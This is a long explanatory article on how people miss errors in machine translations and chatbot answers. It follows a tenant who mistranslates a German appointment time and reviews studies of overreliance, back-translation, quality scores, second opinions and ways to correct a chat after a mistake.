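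Visitors were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English after a misleading error had kept them from answering correctly, but comparing the two did not help those who knew little Spanish. The type of error slightly affected how willing visitors were to use the translator again. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 2.81 after clumsy English, 2.90 after misleading errors and 3.00 after wrong meanings that did no harm. Visitors were therefore at least as reluctant to use the translator again after clumsy wording that misled nobody as after errors that sent people to the wrong place.

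The museum visitors had an easier task than the tenant in some ways. Nothing depended on their answers, and the researchers suspect that people who volunteer for a study in a museum examine translations more carefully than most. The visitors also had the original in front of them and learned at once whether they had chosen correctly, whereas the tenant won't find out until Tuesday.

### A conversation that seems to flow

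In a live chat, people also judge translations by whether the conversation makes sense. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, had 19 pairs of people chat through Google Translate while playing a tenant and a landlord, a cleaner and a client, or a nanny and a parent. One partner wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. They saw only translations of each other's messages and marked confusing ones with an emoji. Several people discovered that they had misunderstood something only when they were shown the original messages in interviews afterwards.

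Participants took fluent wording and a smooth exchange as evidence that the translations were right. In one interview for a nanny, the parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and training with an adrenaline injector. The Igbo speaker playing the nanny understood the translation to mean that the child was stubborn, and replied, "I can handle them." The parent took this as a yes about the allergy and moved on. Each of them saw a sensible message followed by a sensible answer. At the start of the follow-up interview, the participant playing the nanny reported having understood everything.

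One person's sense of how smoothly a conversation went is a poor guide to the other's. In another chat, an Igbo speaker found the conversation smooth, while the English speaker said it would have been very frustrating in real life.

The way people handled confusing messages also hid errors. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 turns in which someone ignored the confusing part, 21 in which someone guessed, and 20 in which someone asked for clarification. These counts are rough, since they depend partly on what participants mentioned in the interviews. Answering only the part that made sense kept the conversation going, and the sender often took the answer as proof that the whole message had come through. When one Igbo speaker wished a partner a good time, the English translation read "I have a night time". The partner took this to mean that nights were fine, and neither caught the misunderstanding.

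People did not always suspect the translation when its wording was odd. An Igbo speaker playing a tenant asked politely when somebody could fix the ceiling, and the request was translated as "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling." The landlord was surprised at the tenant's tone.

Robertson and Díaz reported that misunderstandings nobody noticed at the time were rare. That may partly reflect the quality of machine translation in 2021. Of 628 turns, 236 either caused miscommunication or needed correcting afterwards, and many were so garbled that the problem was obvious. Better systems produce fewer garbled messages, so their remaining errors are more likely to be fluent. The study probably overstates how well people cope, because everyone who wrote in another language also knew English, and bilingual participants could sometimes work out what a literal translation meant. On the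 other hand, a real parent might have asked a second question about the allergy.

### Confident wording, long answers and explanations

The wording around a chatbot's answer also affects how far people believe it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. When the opening expressed strong certainty, they relied on the answer 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

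On a separate set of exam questions, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. Rathi and colleagues multiply the error rate by the rate at which people rely on strongly worded answers to estimate how often such an answer will be wrong and a person will rely on it. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese.

A translation such as "The repairman is coming on Tuesday at 4:30" normally comes without any expression of certainty or doubt. People tend to rely on plain answers like this even more than on emphatic ones.

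Longer answers can also be more convincing without being more informative. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Estimates were highest with long explanations, lower with short ones, and lowest with none. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means telling them apart perfectly, people averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o-mini, are all old now, but the result concerns readers more than models.

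Users may miss more errors in short and long answers than in answers of medium length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged whether GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions were correct. The researchers had reversed the conclusion in seven of the answers and left the reasoning intact. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the wrong answers of medium length, 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. Random guessing would have caught half. However, there were only two or three wrong answers of each length, so the differences may come from the particular questions. The low overall rate is more informative, since a careful reader could have seen that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning.

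Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on whether the reader can check it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated a situation where people could not verify an answer. Seeing the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was correct. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped with questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for applicants to American law schools. With a model's explanation, people corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% when they saw the answer alone. They also agreed with more of its right answers.

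An LSAT question contains what a reader needs to test an explanation, so the reader can spot a bad argument. But if a chatbot tells the tenant that "halb vier" means half past four because "halb" means half and "vier" means four, the tenant has no way to see what is wrong. Even in the LSAT test, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

Studies of chat logs are of limited use here, because people who don't notice an error don't complain about it. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) examined more than 84,000 conversations about money and health with ChatGPT and Gemini from 2025. It looked for users who repeated a request or asked for clarification, and found that length alone did not reliably predict either. The parent in the allergy conversation did neither, so this search would have missed that case. A study of 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai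 has the same limitation, since it can count only trouble visible in the transcript.

### How later steps cover up the first mistake

A clumsy translation at least gives the reader a reason to pause, but a summary can remove that reason. Suppose somebody had asked a chatbot to summarise the chat in which "I have a night time" appeared. The chatbot might well have written "available at night", just as the human partner understood it. Someone who read only the summary would then have seen a normal sentence with a definite but false meaning, and would have had no reason to question it.

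Summaries can also drop the detail that would have raised doubts. Glassman and colleagues point out that readers must know both the summary and the original to detect an omission, and that people who have a summary may be tempted to read the original less carefully. If the landlord's message says the repairman will come at 3:30, right after lunch, a summary reading "Tuesday, 4:30 p.m." omits the mention of lunch that might have made the tenant question the time.

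Users can mistake consistent outputs for confirmation. Glassman and colleagues describe a search for how the chance of having twins changes with a mother's age. Google's AI answer gave a set of percentages, and another box further down the page gave the same ones in a slightly different format. Both had taken them from the same web page, which was about women using assisted reproduction. Clinics often transfer several embryos in that procedure, so the figures did not answer the question. Nothing in the search results indicated this.

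In the second example, two answers about how much folate to take in pregnancy differed by a factor of ten. This time the disagreement prompted the searcher to open both sources, which showed that one recommendation applied only to higher-risk pregnancies. Outputs that all derive from the same mistranslation don't disagree in this way, so users don't have that prompt to check.

The value of agreement can be worked out. Suppose the translation has a 95% chance of giving the right time, which is odds of 19 to 1. When another text gives the same time, the tenant should multiply those odds by

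P(agreement if the translation is right) / P(agreement if the translation is wrong).

A summary that copies the translation agrees with it whether the translation is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that the translation is right stay at 19 to 1 after the summary, the calendar entry and the reply. A friend who reads the German message without seeing the translation provides independent evidence. If the friend would agree with the translation 95% of the time when it is right and 1% of the time when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 95, and agreement raises the odds to 1,805 to 1.

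People don't reliably distinguish independent reports from reports that share a single source. In some psychological experiments, they were equally confident in a conclusion in both cases, even just after saying that independent sources were more believable. Other experiments have given mixed results. Repetition also makes claims more believable, even when the wording changes. By the time the tenant confirms the appointment, 4:30 has appeared in a translation, a summary and a calendar.

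### Whether people become more careful

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people short puzzles designed to tempt them into a wrong first answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Across three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed that answer 73.2% of the time. People can become more careful when they are rewarded for accuracy.

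In the third experiment, half the participants received 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the share who rejected faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

| Puzzle | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
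|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% correct | 64.2% correct |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The bonus and feedback helped in every situation, but people with a faulty chatbot still did much worse than people without one. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. Another 2026 study, described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, found a smaller benefit from money. Among people using a model that was usually wrong, payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, while people without AI reached 27%.

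Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy thinking hard, or who scored higher on a reasoning test, followed fewer wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more followed more. Wharton Executive Education (2026), writing about the same research, warns that the danger peaks where enthusiasm for AI goes together with little inclination to doubt its answers.

These results apply only partly to translation, because extra care helps when it leads people to something they can check. People can often solve a puzzle by stopping to think, but the tenant can't work out what "halb vier" means that way. The museum visitors who began comparing the two texts after a mistake were also trying harder, but without knowing Spanish they did no better.

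*Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi, 2022) reports that clinicians facing a language barrier check machine translations by translating the text back into the original language, using gestures and testing whether the patient has understood. Mistakes in this setting can be dangerous, and the patient is often in the room. This shows that high stakes can change what people do, but it doesn't show how many errors they catch as a result.

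Experience with errors can make people more tolerant of them. In Robertson and Díaz's study, Igbo and Farsi speakers tolerated more errors than others because they were used to poor translations in their languages. When errors are rare, as severe failures in edited documents are, a long run of good results gives users little reason to keep checking. Users may also misread the evidence of an error. If the tenant comes home at four and finds a note from the repairman, he or she may wrongly conclude that the repairman came early.

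## Ways to check a translation you cannot read

Suppose the tenant cautiously has the chatbot draft the reply to the landlord in English first. The chatbot writes "Tuesday at 4:30 p.m. suits me" and translates it as "Dienstag um 16:30 Uhr passt mir". Before sending the German, the tenant pastes it into a separate translation tool, which returns "Tuesday at 4:30 p.m. works for me". That matches the draft, so the tenant sends the reply, even though the repairman is still coming at 3:30.

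The back-translation correctly showed that the German reply means the same as the English draft. The tenant tested nothing else, so finding the mistake requires a different comparison.

### What a comparison covers

Leaving the calendar aside, the tenant's workflow is a chain of five texts: the German message (T₀), its English translation (T₁), the summary (T₂), the English draft (T₃) and the German reply (T₄). Step k turns Tₖ₋₁ into Tₖ. If a mistake enters at step k and the later steps copy it, every text before Tₖ is right and every text from Tₖ onwards is wrong. Comparing Tᵢ with a later text Tⱼ then shows a difference only if

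i < k ≤ j.

A check therefore covers only the steps between the two texts compared. The tenant compared T₃ with T₄, which covers step 4, but the mistake occurred in step 1. Back-translating the reply with ten different tools would give 4:30 every time.

The rule assumes that two mistakes don't cancel each other out. It also misses errors in the original text. If the landlord had typed the wrong time, every comparison would still pass. In *INVAR-Agri*, a study of checks on translated farm machinery manuals, Oksanen (2026) makes the same point about an unsafe instruction that is translated faithfully.

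### Two ways back-translation misleads

Back-translation suits outgoing messages, because the user knows what the original was meant to say. But the text that comes back has been translated twice, and the user sees only the combined effect.

A good translation can come back garbled when it is translated back into the original language. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, used the free online tool Babelfish to translate "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian and back. The Italian was acceptable apart from a possible gender error, but the English came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." A user who judged the Italian by that English would have rejected a usable translation.

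A bad translation can also match the original when translated back. Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, and then translated that back to "tit for tat" perfectly. Somers explains that the systems of the time translated word for word when they couldn't analyse a phrase. Translating word for word in reverse restored the original words.

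Somers tested how common this was by putting four texts of about 100 sentences through five free systems and scoring the translations and back-translations separately. With BLEU, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.04, so a good back-translation was no sign of a good translation. With a second measure, the correlation was 0.61, which Somers considered far too low to be useful. Both measures give credit for matching words even when the sentence makes no sense, and Somers acknowledged that human ratings might have given different results.

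Language models translate far better than Babelfish did. *M-GATE* (2026), which uses round trips to test models, cites recent findings that round-trip scores agree well with people's preferences. But Oksanen notes that the agreement has been strong for whole systems and weak for single sentences, and a user has only one message to judge.

Newer systems can also hide errors by restoring what a text would normally say. Oksanen tested this with 5,332 errors planted in translated manuals in 24 languages. Each error changed one detail, such as a number, a unit, a negation or the strength of an obligation. A small language model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translated the altered sentences back into English, and a program checked whether the error was still visible. Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer and repeated the test.

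| Planted error | Visible before training | Visible after training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 70% | 60% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% |
| Negation removed | 85% | 66% |

In one case, the English manual required users to collect and dispose of used oil, but the altered Estonian version only recommended it. The trained model still wrote "must" when translating back into English, because it had learned how such manuals usually read, and this hid the error. Its scores on standard measures of translation quality had gone up, so a more polished back-translation was not a safer check.

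The model is tiny by current standards, and nobody trains a public chatbot on the tenant's letters. Still, the tenant should worry more that the translation has softened "you must be at home" than that it has changed a phone number.

The value of a clean back-translation depends on how often the return trip leaves an error visible. Let e be the chance that the translation contains a serious error, v the chance that such an error shows in the back-translation, and b the chance that the return trip spoils a good translation. After a clean result, the chance of an error is

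e(1 − v) / [e(1 − v) + (1 − e)(1 − b)].

Suppose e and b are both 5%. If v is 87%, Oksanen's average before training for the error types in the table, a clean back-translation lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 0.7%. If v is 30%, it lowers the chance only to 3.7%. Even when v is 87%, slightly more than half of the alarms are false, because good translations far outnumber bad ones and back-translation introduces errors into some of them.

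The tenant could also check the first step by translating the English version of the landlord's message back into German and comparing it with the original. But this can hide an error or suggest one that isn't there. If the chatbot had written "half four", which is British English for 4:30, a word-for-word back-translation would give "halb vier" and match the original exactly. If it had correctly written "3:30 p.m.", the back-translation might be "15:30 Uhr", which looks nothing like "halb vier" to someone who knows no German.

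### Quality scores for physicians

Quality estimation takes the original and the translation and produces a judgement, usually a number. The user doesn't have to compare anything, but a number doesn't show what is wrong with the translation.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of feedback with back-translation. The study used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions into Chinese. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient and said how confident they were. They then judged the same sentences again, 30 of them with a quality label and 35 with a back-translation by Google Translate.

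The labels came from COMET-QE, which scores a translation between −1 and 1. The researchers converted each score into one of three labels: the meaning was consistent with the source, most of it was preserved, or significant parts were missing. The cut-off points were 0.101 and 0.072, so a difference of only 0.03 could move a translation from the best label to the worst.

On the main measure, physicians gained points for right decisions and lost points for wrong ones, in proportion to their confidence. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations, which is not a reliable change. Yet physicians with back-translations were much better at stopping dangerous translations, as these examples from the paper show.

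| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Fluid drained from a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

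Three bilingual physicians had judged that nine of the 28 translations carried at least a moderate risk. COMET-QE gave two of these nine the best label and five the middle one, so only two came with a clear warning. Physicians who trusted the label had little reason to reject the other seven.

When the translation was good, physicians with back-translations scored lower than those with quality labels, perhaps because good translations sometimes come back garbled. Which check is better therefore depends on how many translations are bad. The researchers had chosen difficult sentences, and 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate. They cite an earlier study in which only 8% of Google's Chinese translations of such instructions risked significant harm. With so few bad translations, physicians would spend more of their time on false alarms, though a missed dose could still matter more than many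 needless calls to an interpreter.

Physicians who saw quality scores rated their confidence in the scores for clinical work at 2.6 out of 5. Those who saw back-translations rated their confidence in Google Translate at only 1.6, even though they let fewer dangerous errors through.

Back-translation can also reassure people. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers wrote requests, such as a note to a hotel, for a system to translate into Czech or Estonian. Seeing a back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers found no significant improvement in the translations. These users could only reword their requests, whereas the physicians could refuse to use a translation. Back-translation seems more useful for deciding whether to send a translation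 than for improving it.

### Highlights, explanations and questions

Some checks also highlight the words in a translation that may be wrong, often in different colours for minor and serious errors. In outgoing messages, however, the highlighted words are in a language the user can't read. A language model can instead explain the problem in the user's own language, but then the user has to trust the explanation.

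Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) developed a check based on questions in *AskQE*. A language model lists the facts in the original English sentence and writes about three questions on them. It answers each question twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong. For the tenant's reply, one question might be "When can the repairman come?" Both answers would be 4:30, because this method compares the same two texts as the back-translation check.

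The questions focus on facts rather than harmless differences in wording. On biomedical translations that professionals had marked for errors, a simulation that used AskQE to accept or reject translations agreed with the professionals 75.75% of the time. A score based on the similarity between the original and the back-translation agreed 68.85% of the time. No people took part in the simulation, and AskQE's result fell to 63.77% when the program compared the answers in a different way.

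AskQE has trouble detecting changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small", and additions that only state what the context implies. It also can't find an error that the back-translation has repaired. Ki and colleagues argued that a good translation system was unlikely to mask errors and would at worst add new ones. Oksanen's later results weaken that assumption, especially for statements of obligation.

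The same team then tested four kinds of help on people (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025, *Should I Share this Translation?*). Americans with little or no Spanish imagined passing on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They judged whether each of 20 Spanish translations was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person. Half were safe. Each participant judged every translation first without help and then with one kind of help. The analysis included 72 people.

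| Help | All translations, before | All translations, after | Safe ones, after | Flawed ones, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation by a language model | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Without help, participants made the correct decision on about 73.3% of the safe translations and 50.9% of the flawed ones. They did no better than guessing on the flawed translations.

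Highlights brought no reliable improvement, and one participant said they were pointless without a translation of the marked words. The question-table group had the best final score, but it had also started ahead. It gained 10.6 points, compared with 11.3 for the back-translation group, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. This matters to users because anyone can make a back-translation, while a question table requires a tool or a carefully written request.

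Explanations were almost as good as questions at exposing flawed translations, but they also led participants to switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% with back-translations and 7.8% with questions. Participants still found all three equally helpful.

Even with the best help, people approved almost a third of the flawed translations. The researchers had GPT-4o insert the errors, and half the examples were flawed, so the exact figures won't carry over to ordinary messages. Participants also knew they were looking for mistakes, and a tenant who is just answering the landlord may look less closely.

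Explanations might improve if developers trained models to compare two texts. Oksanen also tried this, training the same small model to read the English and the translation and report any difference. Before training, it found 19% of the planted errors and flagged 19% of unaltered translations, so it was close to guessing. After training, it found 91% of the errors and flagged 3% of unaltered translations. But it never detected "Nm", a unit of torque, being shortened to "N", and when Oksanen reviewed 20 of its alarms on real Finnish translations, 19 were false.

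A simple program that compared numbers and units found every planted error in them, but it also flagged harmless format changes. It would not help with "halb vier". The German has no digits, so the program would flag both the correct translation, 3:30, and the mistaken 4:30.

### A second translation from another system

The experiments by Mehandru, Zouhar and Ki all concern outgoing text, where the user can read the original, but the tenant's mistake came from an incoming message. Ki and colleagues note that back-translation doesn't suit someone who reads only the language of the translation, since the result would be in a language they don't know.

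The simplest way to check the translation of an incoming message is to give the original to a second system. The tenant pastes the German into another tool and compares the two English versions. If one has 3:30 and the other 4:30, the tenant can see there is a problem without knowing any German. Carpuat and colleagues cite several studies in which users consulted more than one translation tool to understand the errors in each.

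This check misses mistakes that both systems make. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The questions were largely multiple-choice, so there were few ways to be wrong. There are more ways to get a translation wrong, but "halb vier" has one obvious misreading, so two systems that both got it wrong would probably both write 4:30.

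We can repeat the earlier calculation with a second translation system in place of the friend who reads German. The odds that the first translation was right started at 19 to 1. Suppose that when the first system gets the time right, the second agrees in 95% of cases. When the first is wrong, suppose the second is also wrong in 30% of cases and gives the same wrong time in 60% of those, so it repeats the first system's error 18% of the time. Agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.18, raising them to about 100 to 1. That is a useful gain for a minute's work, but far smaller than the gain from the friend's agreement.

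*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested ways to find errors in English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. One method translated the English back into Pali and ranked translations by how much the result differed from the original. Another combined the unfamiliarity of the source passage with a comparison against other systems' translations. When reviewers could check only the riskiest 20% of a sample of 3,000, the first method caught 139 major errors and the second caught 147. Most were the same errors, with 128 caught by both. The sample contained an unusually large share of difficult passages, and because the second method also used unfamiliarity, its result doesn't show how well comparing translations works on its own.

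Song tested second opinions on a different task, in which models looked for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the other models, was no better than a review by Opus 4.6. This suggests that the tenant should consider how good the second system is, as well as whether it is different.

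### Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure

The easiest check is to type "Are you sure about the time?" The German message is still in the chat, so the model may correct itself, but it may also stay consistent with its earlier replies.

Some evidence suggests that models are worse at correcting a mistake when it appears in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how models handled the same errors in their own output and in text from the user. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Models that reason before answering may do better, as in the adding task, where earlier mistakes did not affect them.

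A fresh chat should therefore be a better place to check work, and Song tested this. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 pieces of work both in the session that had produced them and in a new session with only the finished text. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session | 28.6% |
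| Same session, first review | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a first review in the original session. That first review found slightly more of the errors than the new session did, 28.3% against 27.1%, but it also raised more false alarms. An earlier version of the paper reported that the new session was better than both, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified.

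So a model does not reliably review its own work better in a fresh chat, and asking a second time in the old chat seems to add mostly noise. Repeatedly expressing doubt can also make a model abandon a right answer, as Guo and colleagues found with medical questions. If the chatbot changes 4:30 to 3:30 after the tenant asks again, the tenant has no good reason to prefer the second answer.

A stronger reason to make the back-translation outside the original chat is that the model's input there still includes the English draft. When the tenant asks for the German reply in English, the model can reproduce that draft without relying on the German. Google Translate, which made the back-translations for the physicians and for Ki's participants, received only the translated text. Nobody seems to have measured how often a chatbot copies the draft. Oksanen's trained model shows that a back-translator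 can restore expected wording even without access to the original, so including the original is unlikely to make the check more reliable. Pasting only the German into a new chat or another tool avoids the risk of copying.

A new chat can also repeat the error if the tenant includes it in the question. "Does 'The repairman is coming on Tuesday at 4:30' sound right?" leaves out the German, so the model can't check the translation against it. "Is it true that 'halb vier' means 4:30?" includes the German but suggests the wrong answer. A better question is "What time is 'halb vier' on a 24-hour clock?"

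### Where to place a check

The table applies each check to the tenant's workflow. The last column assumes that the new translation or answer is itself correct.

| Check | Texts compared | Steps covered | Is the wrong time visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translate the reply and compare it with the draft | T₃ and T₄ | 4 | No |
| Ask questions about the draft and the back-translated reply | T₃ and T₄ | 4 | No |
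| Read the summary against the draft | T₂ and T₃ | 3 | No |
| Get a quality score for the first translation | T₀ and T₁ | 1 | Only as a low score |
| Highlight errors in the first translation | T₀ and T₁ | 1 | Yes, if the system marks "4:30" |
| Translate the German message again with another system | T₀ and T₁ | 1 | Yes |
| Ask about "halb vier" in a new chat | T₀ and T₁ | 1 | Yes |
| Translate the message and the reply afresh and compare the two | T₀ and T₄ | 1 to 4 | Yes |

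Highlights would be more useful here than in the sharing experiment because they would mark English words, so the tenant could see that the time was in doubt.

The last check uses the same back-translation that failed at the start of this section, but the tenant now compares it with a fresh translation of the landlord's message instead of the English draft. The "4:30" in the back-translation matches the draft, while the fresh translation has "3:30", so the tenant can see the error. This check covers the whole chain, but it can't show which step caused the problem, and it works only for details that appear in both German texts.

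It also comes late, when the tenant already has a wrong calendar entry and may have booked the dentist. Neither of these is a step between the message and the reply. A check on the first translation protects everything that depends on it, so the best time for a single check is right after the German message is translated into English, before the tenant asks for anything else.

If the tenant replies, a second check belongs just before sending. The tenant can translate the German reply back into English outside the chat and compare the result with both the landlord's message and the draft. The steps in between need less checking because the tenant can read their inputs and outputs in English.

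Two checks per exchange take little effort when arranging an appointment, but few people will do them for every message. They are best saved for details where a mistake would cause real trouble, such as times, amounts, obligations and anything with a "not" in it. For those, the tenant can ask about the specific fact instead of rereading the whole letter. If two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, but the tenant doesn't yet know which.

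## How to recover once an error has surfaced

The tenant now has two English versions of the landlord's message, one with 3:30 and the other with 4:30. The landlord knows which is right, so the tenant can ask, ideally with both times in digits: "15:30 oder 16:30?" Suppose the landlord answers "15:30". The chat still has the wrong time in the translation, the summary, the calendar entry and the German reply, and the tenant wants the chatbot's help to correct them.

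| What the tenant can do | What it keeps | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the time and go on | The whole chat | The wrong replies stay in the history |
| Restate everything in the same chat | The whole chat, plus one complete and correct message | The wrong replies stay in the history, and the message takes longer to write |
| Start a new chat | Only what the tenant pastes in | Useful drafts and details, unless the tenant copies them |
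| Find the faulty reply and remove it | Everything that doesn't depend on the mistake | The tenant may pick the wrong reply |

Some chatbots let users edit an earlier message and continue from there. That removes the faulty reply and everything after it, so it works like a partial restart.

### Correcting the chatbot

A correction adds a message to the history and deletes nothing. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested how well models recover when a false claim stays in view. In one test question, the user asks whether toads are frogs (they are), insists more and more firmly that they aren't, and then withdraws the claim. Shnaidman compared the model's next answer with its answer to the same question in a fresh conversation. If w is the wrong answer that the user pushed, the measure is

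gap = P(w after the withdrawal) − P(w in a fresh conversation).

The study tested seven small open models on two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions, for 14 combinations of model and question set. A combination counted as recovered only if the gap was close to zero and the model's accuracy and confidence were back near normal.

| What followed the false claims | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
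| A request to ignore them | 2 of 14 |
| A statement by the user that they were wrong | 2 of 14 |
| A request to verify the answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary in place of the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| Removal of the conversation | 14 of 14 |

Removing all the false claims is almost guaranteed to work perfectly, because the model then receives nearly the same input as in a fresh conversation. Partial removal is more informative. In five badly affected combinations, the average gap was 0.46 with the full history, 0.28 after Shnaidman removed all but the mildest false claims, and zero only when none were left.

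Supplying evidence worked much better than only retracting the false claims. When Shnaidman left the claims in place but added a block of trusted information, 92.9% of answers were correct, compared with 36.8% after a request to ignore the claims. The block came from the test's own answer key, so the model had more or less been given the answer. But the tenant can also give the chatbot the answer after hearing from the landlord. "That's wrong, check again" doesn't include the correct time. The tenant could instead write, "The landlord has confirmed that 'halb vier' means 15:30, so change the calendar entry and the reply," which states the fact and where to correct it.

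The tenant is probably in less danger than the low recovery rates suggest. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the errors came from a user who had argued for them repeatedly. In the maths conversations of Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.5 lost only two points when the user changed two details. A current chatbot will most likely get the time right after one clear correction. It is less certain to recheck what it worked out from the old time, such as its assurance that the tenant could see the dentist until four.

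### Restating everything

Laban and colleagues tested whether restating details would reduce the losses they had found in split conversations. In one version, the simulated user repeated all the earlier details each time it added a new one. In the other, the split conversation ran unchanged until the end, when the simulated user told the model that its answers had been wrong, listed every detail and asked it to try again. The scores are averages over the Python, database, software command and maths tasks.

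| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the details as a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One new detail per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new detail per message, with all earlier ones repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One new detail per message, then a full restatement | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The paper reports that constant repetition recovered 15 to 20% of the loss, but its scores work out to 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. The final restatement recovered about half the loss with both models, though some of that may come from the extra attempt the models got.

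Laban and colleagues call the final restatement unrealistic, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. That objection matters for preventing errors, but somebody who has just discovered one can easily write a message that says the earlier answers were wrong and lists everything again.

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the list came in the final message of a failed conversation than when a list with the same content came at the start. GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. This is the study's clearest sign that starting a new chat works better than restating the list in the old one.

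Two settings that developers can change did little. One was the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification. The average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Scores rose by nearly seven points on Python tasks but fell by six on commands to software.

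The other setting is temperature. Lowering it to zero still left GPT-4o's unreliability near 30 points in split conversations. For GPT-4o-mini, the same change made no difference unless the simulated user's messages were also made less random, which a real user can't do.

The researchers tested these remedies only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both long out of date. Newer models lose less performance when a task is split across several turns, so there is less for a restatement to recover.

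### Starting again without bringing the error along

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation with the same information if the current one has gone wrong and there is time. They suggest first gathering the requirements into a single instruction by asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far", then taking the result to the new chat. They describe both steps as cumbersome workarounds.

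If the user asks the old chat for the list, the error can carry over into it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes AC3, a system that does the consolidating automatically. Before the chatbot replies, one call to a model lists what the user wants, using only the user's messages. A second call compares the chatbot's earlier work with that list. The software then either adds this analysis to the conversation or rebuilds the conversation around it. In one test with GPT-5-mini, the researchers added the analysis to the conversation and varied what the first call could see.

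| Version | Maths | Python | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| List made from the user's messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| List made with the chatbot's replies in view | 40% | 11% | 8% |

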